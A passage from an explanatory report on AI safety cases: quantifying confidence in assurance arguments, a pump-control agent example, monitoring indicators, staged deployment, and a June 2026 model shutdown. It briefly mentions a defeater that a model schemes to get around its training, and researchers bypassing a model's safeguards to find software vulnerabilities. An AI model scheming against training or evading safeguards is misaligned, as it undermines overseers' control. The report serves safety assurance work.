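When each sub-claim covers a different hazard, Bloomfield and Rushby average the confidence in each, weighted by the hazard's share of the risk. In their example, confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% gives 90.5% overall. That is a reasonable estimate of the probability that the system will handle the next incident, whichever hazard it involves. But the probability that the system handles all three hazards can't exceed 80%, the lowest of the three figures.

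### Three methods on one example

Suppose the water company's argument has only two sub-claims, with invented levels of confidence:

- A: the enforcement layer blocks every command that breaks the limits (95%).
- B: no outside computer can command the pumps except through the layer (90%).

The conclusion needs both. Joint confidence is 85.5% if they are independent, and somewhere between 85% and 90% otherwise.

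A Bayesian network is a diagram showing which factors influence one another, with probabilities for how strongly. Here, one contractor may have both installed the layer and drawn up the list of connections. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the contractor worked carefully. Careful work makes A 98% likely and B 95% likely, while careless work makes them 68% and 45% likely. Averaged over both possibilities, A is still 95% likely and B 90% likely, but joint confidence rises slightly, to 86.9%, because the two sub-claims tend to be true or false together.

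The network is more useful when the evidence changes. If an engineer finds a connection missing from the list, B is false, and the chance that the contractor was careful drops from 90% to 45%. Confidence in A falls from 95% to 81.5%, even though nobody has retested the layer. This drop gives the assessor a reason to reopen that part of the review.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a network to examine software testing. With their invented figures, an incorrect system passes its tests 33% of the time, mainly because the answers the testers check against may be wrong. Requiring a specification that testers can check more easily cuts this to 13%. They warn that software can't produce such a network from a safety case, because the argument doesn't record which facts depend on which. Someone who knows the station has to identify those dependencies, including the one involving the contractor.

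Belief functions keep lack of evidence separate from evidence against a claim. The best-known version is Dempster-Shafer theory. A related method, subjective logic, describes each claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, calculate them from r pieces of evidence for the claim and s pieces against it:

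- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

If engineers have tried 38 times to get a bad command past the layer and failed every time, belief in A is 38/40, or 0.95. If they have tried 18 times to reach the pumps by another route and failed every time, belief in B is 18/20, or 0.9. If the evidence for A and B is independent, Dempster-Shafer theory puts belief in both at 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. The remaining 0.145 is all uncertainty, because nobody has found evidence against either sub-claim. The company therefore has a reason to pay for more tests, but not yet for repairs.

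But the formula can mislead. If engineers failed to reach the pumps 180 times and reached them 18 times, belief in B would still be 0.9, even though reaching them once proves B false. Counting evidence for and against works for a claim about how often something happens, but not for a claim that it never happens.

Herd and colleagues also distinguish independent evidence from overlapping evidence. If a second team independently made another 18 failed attempts, belief in B would rise to 36/38, or about 0.95. If both teams had worked from the same site drawing, the assessor should average their results, which leaves belief at 0.9. For each link in the argument, Herd and colleagues ask how far to believe the conclusion if the premise is true and how far if it is false. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that belief functions are plausible for weighing evidence, but think these functions poorly represent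 the logical steps built on that evidence.

The Delphi method collects expert judgement over several rounds. Experts give their estimates and reasons separately, a facilitator circulates a summary, and the experts revise their estimates. Suppose four engineers put their confidence in B at 99%, 98%, 97% and 96%, and an electrician puts it at 60%. The average is 90%. The electrician explains that an old modem may still be connected, and in the next round the five estimates average 73%. If confidence in A stays at 95%, joint confidence falls to about 69%. The company would then learn more by sending someone to look for the modem than by running a third round.

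### A trial on a frontier AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried to measure confidence in part of a published template for arguing that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They chose the claim that the developer would take the model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. This allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down.

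They followed Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, checking the logic and looking for defeaters before calculating anything. The fragment has seven elements that need a probability: three pieces of evidence and four supporting assumptions. Multiplying illustrative values between 60% and 90% gives about 17% confidence in the claim, while adding up the doubts gives a lower bound of zero. Reaching 95% by either calculation would require about 99.3% confidence in every element, and a complete safety case has many more than seven elements.

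Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example and found that multiplication is exactly right, since each step depends on the one before. For example, a developer can't revise its safety case for an attack it hasn't detected. The low figure therefore follows from the values chosen, and the difficulty is finding evidence for better ones.

Barrett and colleagues had no panel of human experts, so they ran a Delphi process with 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, in roles such as economist and policy analyst. They first tested the process on 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, and its probabilities were more accurate than those of human forecasters on the website Metaculus. They then used it to estimate how likely eight defeaters in the template were to prove justified. The estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of them and 19% for the eighth, the possibility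 that a model schemes to get around its training. Across ten repeat runs, the estimates typically differed by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

These results are a weak basis for a safety decision. Success on general forecasting questions doesn't show that the panel can judge a particular company's shutdown procedure, and nobody knows the right answers for the defeaters. The copies also share one model's blind spots, so 50 of them provide much less independent opinion than 50 people would. A stronger model would probably forecast better, but its copies would still share blind spots.

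Barrett and colleagues' practical proposals are more useful. They decide which doubt to investigate first by adding the probability that the doubt is justified to the confidence gained by removing it, then dividing the sum by the effort required. In their example, a doubt about detecting attacks scores 1.38 and a doubt about the shutdown procedure scores 0.85, so the team should start with detection. The two terms need careful weighting, because the probability contributes 1.25 to the first score and the gain in confidence only about 0.13. They also recommend including outsiders whose job is to find flaws, and suggest that a developer might make a weaker claim and support it better. For example, a claim that the chance of losses above a stated sum is below a stated percentage may be easier to defend than a claim of no unacceptable risk.

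### Can anyone trust the numbers?

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 NASA report that preceded their 2017 journal paper, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques and found that nine of them gave implausible answers in some examples. They stayed as close as they could to the inventors' own examples and settings so that nobody could blame the results on misuse.

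In one example, a safety argument covers 21 hazards, with good evidence that engineers have dealt with each. Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that strongly suggested engineers had not dealt with it. The calculated support for the whole system fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the other hazards outweighed it. When they relabelled 19 of the hazards as one, without changing the system or how engineers managed it, support fell to 0.08. Another technique gave 89.5% confidence in a system's safety when confidence in the completeness of the hazard list was 85%, and still gave 86.4% when confidence in the list was only 0.1%.

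Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results because they calculate nothing until an assessor has accepted every step as sound. The assessor would have rejected the argument with the contradicted hazard before any calculation. They also multiply by confidence in the hazard list, so 85% confidence in the list gives 76.5% overall. This answers the particular examples well, but it also means that the conclusion depends mostly on the assessor's earlier judgement, which the number only refines. Bloomfield and Rushby largely accept this, and recommend the numbers mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more effort would help.

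Graydon and Holloway found no strong evidence that any of the techniques they examined for quantifying confidence in an argument gives trustworthy results in practice. The best evidence they found was an experiment with 31 students and a survey of 21 safety experts. They propose three tests: different analysts should get similar answers from the same argument, different acceptable arguments for the same system should score similarly, and systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents. Passing the first test alone proves little, because a technique that always gave "medium" would pass it. The language-model panel has done well on something like the first test but has not been tested on the other two. Practitioners also seem sceptical. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, in which 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

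Avoiding numbers also has dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure. They illustrate the danger of relying on numbers with the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on a numerical risk estimate despite engineers' serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

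### A verdict with its doubts attached

The alternative to a single figure is a reasoned verdict, in which the assessor recommends a decision and lists the doubts that remain. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a sentencing statement. The assessor explains why the reasoning holds, which doubts they explored and what evidence would prove them wrong. For the pump agent, it might read:

> I recommend running the agent for six months within its stated limits, but I could not resolve three doubts. First, the enforcement layer may let a command through unchecked while it restarts, although it let none through in 50 attempts. Staff should disconnect the agent before any restart. Second, the pumps may have an unlisted connection. The station manager is responsible for resolving this doubt, and I would withdraw my recommendation if the electricity meter showed an unexplained pump start. Third, two pump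 starts an hour may damage the old main, so the limit should be one an hour until a pipe engineer has reported.

The assessor also has to judge whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt significant if it poses too much risk on its own, and somebody has to resolve it before the system runs. Minor doubts are acceptable individually but can add up. For example, 10 warnings from a code checker might be tolerable, but 100 might not be. Negligible doubts don't matter even in large numbers.

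A verdict like this is easier to challenge than a figure of 86.9%, because a reader who knows about pipes can dispute the third item without understanding the other two. But the verdict depends heavily on the assessor, and the evidence that such verdicts are accurate is no better than the evidence for the numbers. The assessor can make the verdict less vague by putting figures on individual doubts where data exist, such as the upper limit of about 6% from the restart test.

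### What each answer lets people decide

| Form of answer | What it can help someone decide | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious bound | A regulator can require a safeguard that works even if the argument is wrong | How dangerous the system really is |
| Bayesian network | A board can choose which shared cause of failure to investigate | Whether the probabilities are right |
| Belief functions | A board can choose between paying for more tests and paying for repairs | Whether the claim is true |
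| Expert estimates | A minister can see that specialists disagree, and delay approval until they have checked the disputed fact | Who is right |
| Reasoned verdict | A regulator can attach conditions to its permission, and a minister or board can accept named doubts | How much the doubts add up to |

The confidence required depends on the decision as well as the system, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend assessing how critical each is. A board could reasonably require less confidence to approve a six-month trial that the duty controller can stop at any moment than to scrap the old timetable and its equipment.

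Presentation can also influence the decision. Barrett and colleagues advise telling executives that there is a 10% chance of harm rather than a 90% chance of no harm, because the second wording tends to encourage risk-taking. They also suggest showing the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the extent of expert agreement and the calculated confidence in one chart, so that a high score on one can't hide a low score on another.

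A minister asked to approve the benefits assistant could do little with a report of 92% confidence, because the figure doesn't show who would suffer if the argument were wrong. If the assessor instead reported a doubt about whether claimants in hospital could respond within 14 days, the minister could extend their deadline or refuse approval until the office had found a way to reach them.

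## Keeping the case valid after deployment

The sample verdict on the pump agent allowed six months of operation, after which the case must be reassessed. A safety case describes a pumping station as it was when the assessor examined it. Models, gauges, customers and staff change afterwards, so a claim can become false even if the document stays the same.

### How a sound case becomes false

Some changes happen on a known date, such as when the supplier releases a new model, the company replaces a level gauge, or a housing estate connects to the main and raises night-time demand. Slow changes are harder to notice. Carlucci and colleagues looked for slow changes in their generic AI company using the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm even though no part has failed.

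Safeguards could weaken over months. Staff might grant exceptions to the agent's permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the agent's output grows. Each decision would be reasonable on its own, but all of them would respond to the same pressure to get work done, so every safeguard would weaken at once. A safety case that relied on one safeguard to catch what another missed would then be too optimistic.

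An agent's past work can also become the standard for judging its future work. For example, a benefits office that tests its assistant against last year's decisions is partly comparing it with the assistant's own earlier proposals. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and have not confirmed that either pattern occurs in practice.

The pumping station's safety case could become invalid without anyone breaking a rule. A technician might extend the agent's credential from one hour to 24 because renewals kept failing, and a manager might raise the upper water limit for a hot week and forget to lower it.

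People can also change the system without changing any of its settings. Thapa and colleagues call the unapproved or undocumented use of AI at work "shadow AI". If controllers started pasting approval requests into a public chatbot, they would be following another model's advice, but the safety case would still count them as a separate check on the agent.

### Tying each claim to a measurement

A safety performance indicator is a measurement taken in operation that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Carmen Cârlan and colleagues applied this method to frontier models in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). According to Lee and colleagues, the paper proposes a management system that links claims to live measurements and partly automates revisions to the safety case. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the system on a template about cyber capabilities.

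Later work has mostly offered more designs. Lee and colleagues propose three connected tools: a builder that updates the safety case after each round of testing, a validator that government bodies or accredited assessors use to check it, and a registry that keeps approved versions so auditors can trace changes.

For the pump agent, the number of hazardous commands that reach the plant is too slow an indicator. The acceptance criterion allows about 0.9 a year, and a system with twice that rate would still have a 17% chance of a year without one. The company needs to measure more frequent problems that occur before a hazardous command reaches the plant.

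| Claim | Indicator | Limit | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside computer can command the pumps except through the enforcement layer | Pump starts on the electricity meter that are missing from the log | One unexplained start | The station manager disconnects the agent |
| The level gauge is accurate | Difference between the gauge and a second sensor | 2 percentage points for ten minutes | The layer switches to the fixed timetable automatically |
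| Night-time demand lowers the reservoir by 4 points an hour | Average fall over the past week | Below 3 or above 5 | The control engineer corrects the forecast |
| The model proposes fewer than one hazardous command in 1,000 | Hazardous proposals in the log | Three in a month | The head of operations reduces the agent's authority |
| The agent has only the access in its authority statement | Number and age of exceptions | Any exception older than 30 days | The head of cyber security withdraws it |
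| Staff can take over in time | Time to regain control in drills | 30 minutes | The head of operations suspends the agent at night until staff have retrained |

The limit of three hazardous proposals a month is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. At the claimed rate of one in 1,000, the agent would make about 0.7 a month, and chance alone would produce three or more in a month about once every two years. If the true rate tripled, the company would notice after 2.7 months on average. A limit of four would cut false alarms to about one every 12 years but take more than twice as long to reveal the same problem. The company should set the limit before the agent starts work, because a manager who has just seen a count of three will be tempted to raise it to four.

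Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking permission exceptions, how long staff take to act on an alert, and each reviewer's workload. They would publish only totals and give the details to a designated auditor, because a list of open exceptions would help an attacker.

An indicator that stays at zero may be broken. Engineers should occasionally cause the event it measures, for instance by starting a pump by hand without logging it, and check that somebody responds.

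### Which changes need a review

A partial review covers the claims that depend on what has changed. The company needs a full review, which starts again from the top claim, when the boundary, use, setting or list of hazards has changed.

| Change | Review |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices move within the range already tested | None, but staff record it |
| The company fits a new gauge or corrects the demand forecast | Partial: claims about readings and predicted levels |
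| The supplier changes the model, its filters or its terms | Partial: every claim that relies on them |
| Night staffing falls from two controllers to one | Partial: approvals and takeover |
| The agent gains a tool, a third pump or a second reservoir | Full |
| An incident reveals a hazard missing from the list | Full |
| Two years have passed since the last full review | Full, because small changes add up |

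The company should record which versions, settings and supplier terms each piece of evidence covers, so that it can quickly find the claims affected by a change. Terms matter because a supplier can change the risk without changing the model's answers. For example, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of customers' data with its Fable 5 model, which a benefits office would have to consider under its claims about privacy.

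### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppose the supplier announces that version 5 will replace version 4. The pumps, limits and enforcement layer stay the same. With invented figures for engineers' time, the company's evidence might fare as follows:

| Evidence | After the change | Days of work originally | Days to renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Survives, after a check for anything new that version 5 can do | 40 | 5 |
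| Proof and exhaustive check of the enforcement layer | Survives, because its code and inputs are the same | 60 | 0 |
| Inspections of the network, gauges and water main | Survive, unless version 5 needs a new connection | 30 | 3 |
| Simulated hours, planted instructions and other trials of the model | Lapse, though engineers can reuse the simulator and the test cases | 50 | 40 |
| Tests of how well controllers catch bad commands | Partly lapse, because version 5 may make more plausible mistakes | 20 | 10 |

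The company therefore repeats 58 of its 200 days of work. A capability-first company might have spent 150 of its 200 days testing the model, tuning filters to the model's mistakes and measuring how well staff catch the rest, and it would have to repeat nearly all of that. With two new models a year, it would spend almost 300 days repeating work, compared with 116 for the first company. The real ratio will vary with how much of the argument depends on the model's behaviour.

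The trials can also be shorter. If the argument relied on the model alone, the company would need another 29,956 trouble-free commands to show that fewer than one in 10,000 is hazardous. If the enforcement layer stops at least nine in ten of the model's hazardous proposals, the company only has to show that fewer than one in 1,000 of version 5's proposals is hazardous, which takes 2,995 trouble-free commands.

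The proof still holds, but the "nine in ten" figure needs new evidence, because version 5 may make more of the mistakes that the written limits don't cover, such as pump starts that stay within the limit but wear out the old main. Carlucci and colleagues describe a related danger, that monitors tuned to the old model can become unreliable as soon as the new one replaces it.

Much less of a safety case remains valid after a model is replaced if the case cannot rely on an enforcement layer. An agency that replaced GPT-4o in the tender evaluation system, for example, would have to repeat its whole trial.

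A supplier may change a model without announcing it. The company using the model can check for this by running the same 50 test situations every night and comparing the answers with earlier ones. A sudden shift in the answers would justify a review even if the supplier still reported the same version number.

### Widening authority in stages

Staged deployment lets the company collect evidence while mistakes are still cheap. With shadow running added at the start and criteria for each move, the stages suggested earlier for the pump agent might look like this:

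| Stage | Authority | Moves up after | Moves back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | None: the agent's proposals go only to a log | 2,995 hourly proposals, none of them hazardous | Not applicable |
| Advice | Controllers see its proposals and enter the commands | Three months in which controllers catch 27 of 30 planted errors | Controllers accept a hazardous proposal that nobody planted |
| Limited control | One pump, with the reservoir between 50% and 80% | Six months with no indicator over its limit, and two successful takeover drills | Any indicator crosses its limit |
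| Full control | Both pumps, between 40% and 90% | Not applicable | Any indicator crosses its limit |

At each stage, the company needs to argue only for the authority the agent has at that stage. During shadow running, controllers should not see the agent's proposals, because they might start to follow them, and the company could no longer tell how the controllers' own decisions would have differed. In the NHS prostate trial, pathologists took a similar precaution by locking their own reports before opening the AI's output.

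The head of operations and the assessor should both have to agree in writing before the agent moves up a stage. The duty controller should be able to move the agent back immediately, without anyone else's approval. The company then has to find the cause and repeat the stage. If a hazardous command reaches the pumps at any stage, the agent should return to shadow running.

These stages take at least 13 months, so if the supplier releases a new model every six months, an agent that started again each time would never reach full control. The company could instead leave version 4 in charge while version 5 runs in shadow for four months, then let version 5 start at limited control. This works only if the contract keeps both versions available for that long. If the supplier withdraws version 4 early, the pumps should go back to the timetable until version 5 is ready.

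### Running the station without the AI

The timetable is a good fallback only while it still suits the station. If demand grew by 15% over five years and nobody adjusted the timetable, the company would discover that it no longer suited the station only when the agent failed. Running the pumps on the timetable for one randomly chosen week in ten would expose the problem early and let the company keep comparing the timetable with the agent, though it would give up about a tenth of the agent's savings. The timetable should run on the station's own controllers so that it still works if the internet connection fails.

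The layer also has to switch in time. Suppose both pumps start at 2 am with the reservoir at 62%, and then the supplier's service stops. Without another command, the reservoir would overflow at about 5.10 am. If the layer switches to the timetable whenever a command is five minutes late, it does so when the reservoir is at about 75%.

Controllers need practice for failures that the timetable can't handle, such as a burst main. If ten controllers share the shifts and the agent fails three times a year, each will face a failure about every three years. Twenty exercise shifts a year without the agent or the timetable would give each controller two and take up less than 2% of all shifts. The exercises should include night shifts and new staff, since a weekday morning drill with the most experienced controller provides little evidence about either.

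If the company withdraws the agent permanently, it should cancel the credential and remove the network connection as well as switch off the model. Otherwise, an unmonitored route towards the pumps remains.

### The June 2026 cut-off

Operators also have to plan for losing access to the model when neither they nor the supplier's equipment is at fault. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not give specific details of the security concern behind it. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

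Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities, and that the government had learned of it. Anthropic's tests showed that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department acted under export control law. Its position that giving someone access to a model counts as an export was new, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Commerce Secretary confirmed the change.

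Access depended partly on where an organisation was based. White House officials signalled that there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain, according to *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026). On 26 June, the US government let a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the security company Dragos, had kept a preview version throughout, but that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 only in September, according to *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (Euronews, 2026).

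The order probably did little direct harm to essential services, because the models had been out for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. The same order would be much more serious for a model that had run a public service for a year. If the benefits office lost its assistant for the same 19 days, about 2,600 reports would arrive. If staff could handle half by hand, 1,300 would remain. If the office then processed reports 10% faster than new ones arrived, it would need about three months to clear the backlog. Under its rules no payment would stop in the meantime, but a claimant who had reported a new disability might wait all that time for an increase.

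Contracts offer operators little protection if a supplier shuts down a model. A legal commentary on Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend a service that the law prohibits and exclude its liability for the consequences. Hosting the model in Britain would not necessarily help, because the supplier could still shut it down remotely. The commentary argues that British operators must now treat a shutdown as a foreseeable risk in their resilience plans. It recommends limiting AI in critical processes and considering older models, which governments have less reason to restrict.

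Similarly, India's banking regulator expects banks to consider switching providers or bringing the work back in-house. Viswanathan and Wadehra's *Building Resilience In The Age Of Export-Controlled AI* calls the in-house option unfeasible, partly because banks lack the computing hardware. A water company may have an easier choice, because scheduling two pumps might need only a small model on its own computer, or no AI.

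A second supplier's model can serve as a fallback only if the company has tested it beforehand, which should include shadow running. Without that testing, the enforcement layer would still block commands that broke the limits, but nobody would know how often the model produced them.

The safety case may also need a review when an outage ends. Fable 5 came back with a new safety filter that blocks harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. An operator that had tested only Fable 5 could therefore receive some answers from an untested model. This might happen to the pump agent if a maintenance note described a security flaw in a controller.

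### Fragility across a whole sector

A company can measure its own dependence on a supplier, but it can't easily see whether other companies depend on the same one. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes a project with the UK AI Security Institute to develop indicators of this shared dependence. The project team is collecting detailed evidence on energy and water, with further analysis of food and telecommunications, and plans to check its framework in workshops with operators and regulators.

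The framework separates how much a sector uses AI, what makes that use fragile, and how well organisations have prepared for failures. Possible sources of fragility include staff losing their skills and reliance on a few suppliers. The project description does not yet give results or limits for the indicators. But the separation is useful because two companies with the same agent can differ greatly in how long they could run without it.

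A water regulator could start by asking every company which model it uses, how many hours it can operate without the model, and when it last tried doing so. The answers would matter most for emergency plans in which companies lend each other staff. If eight out of ten companies relied on the same model, a single order like the one in June could leave all eight needing help at the same time.
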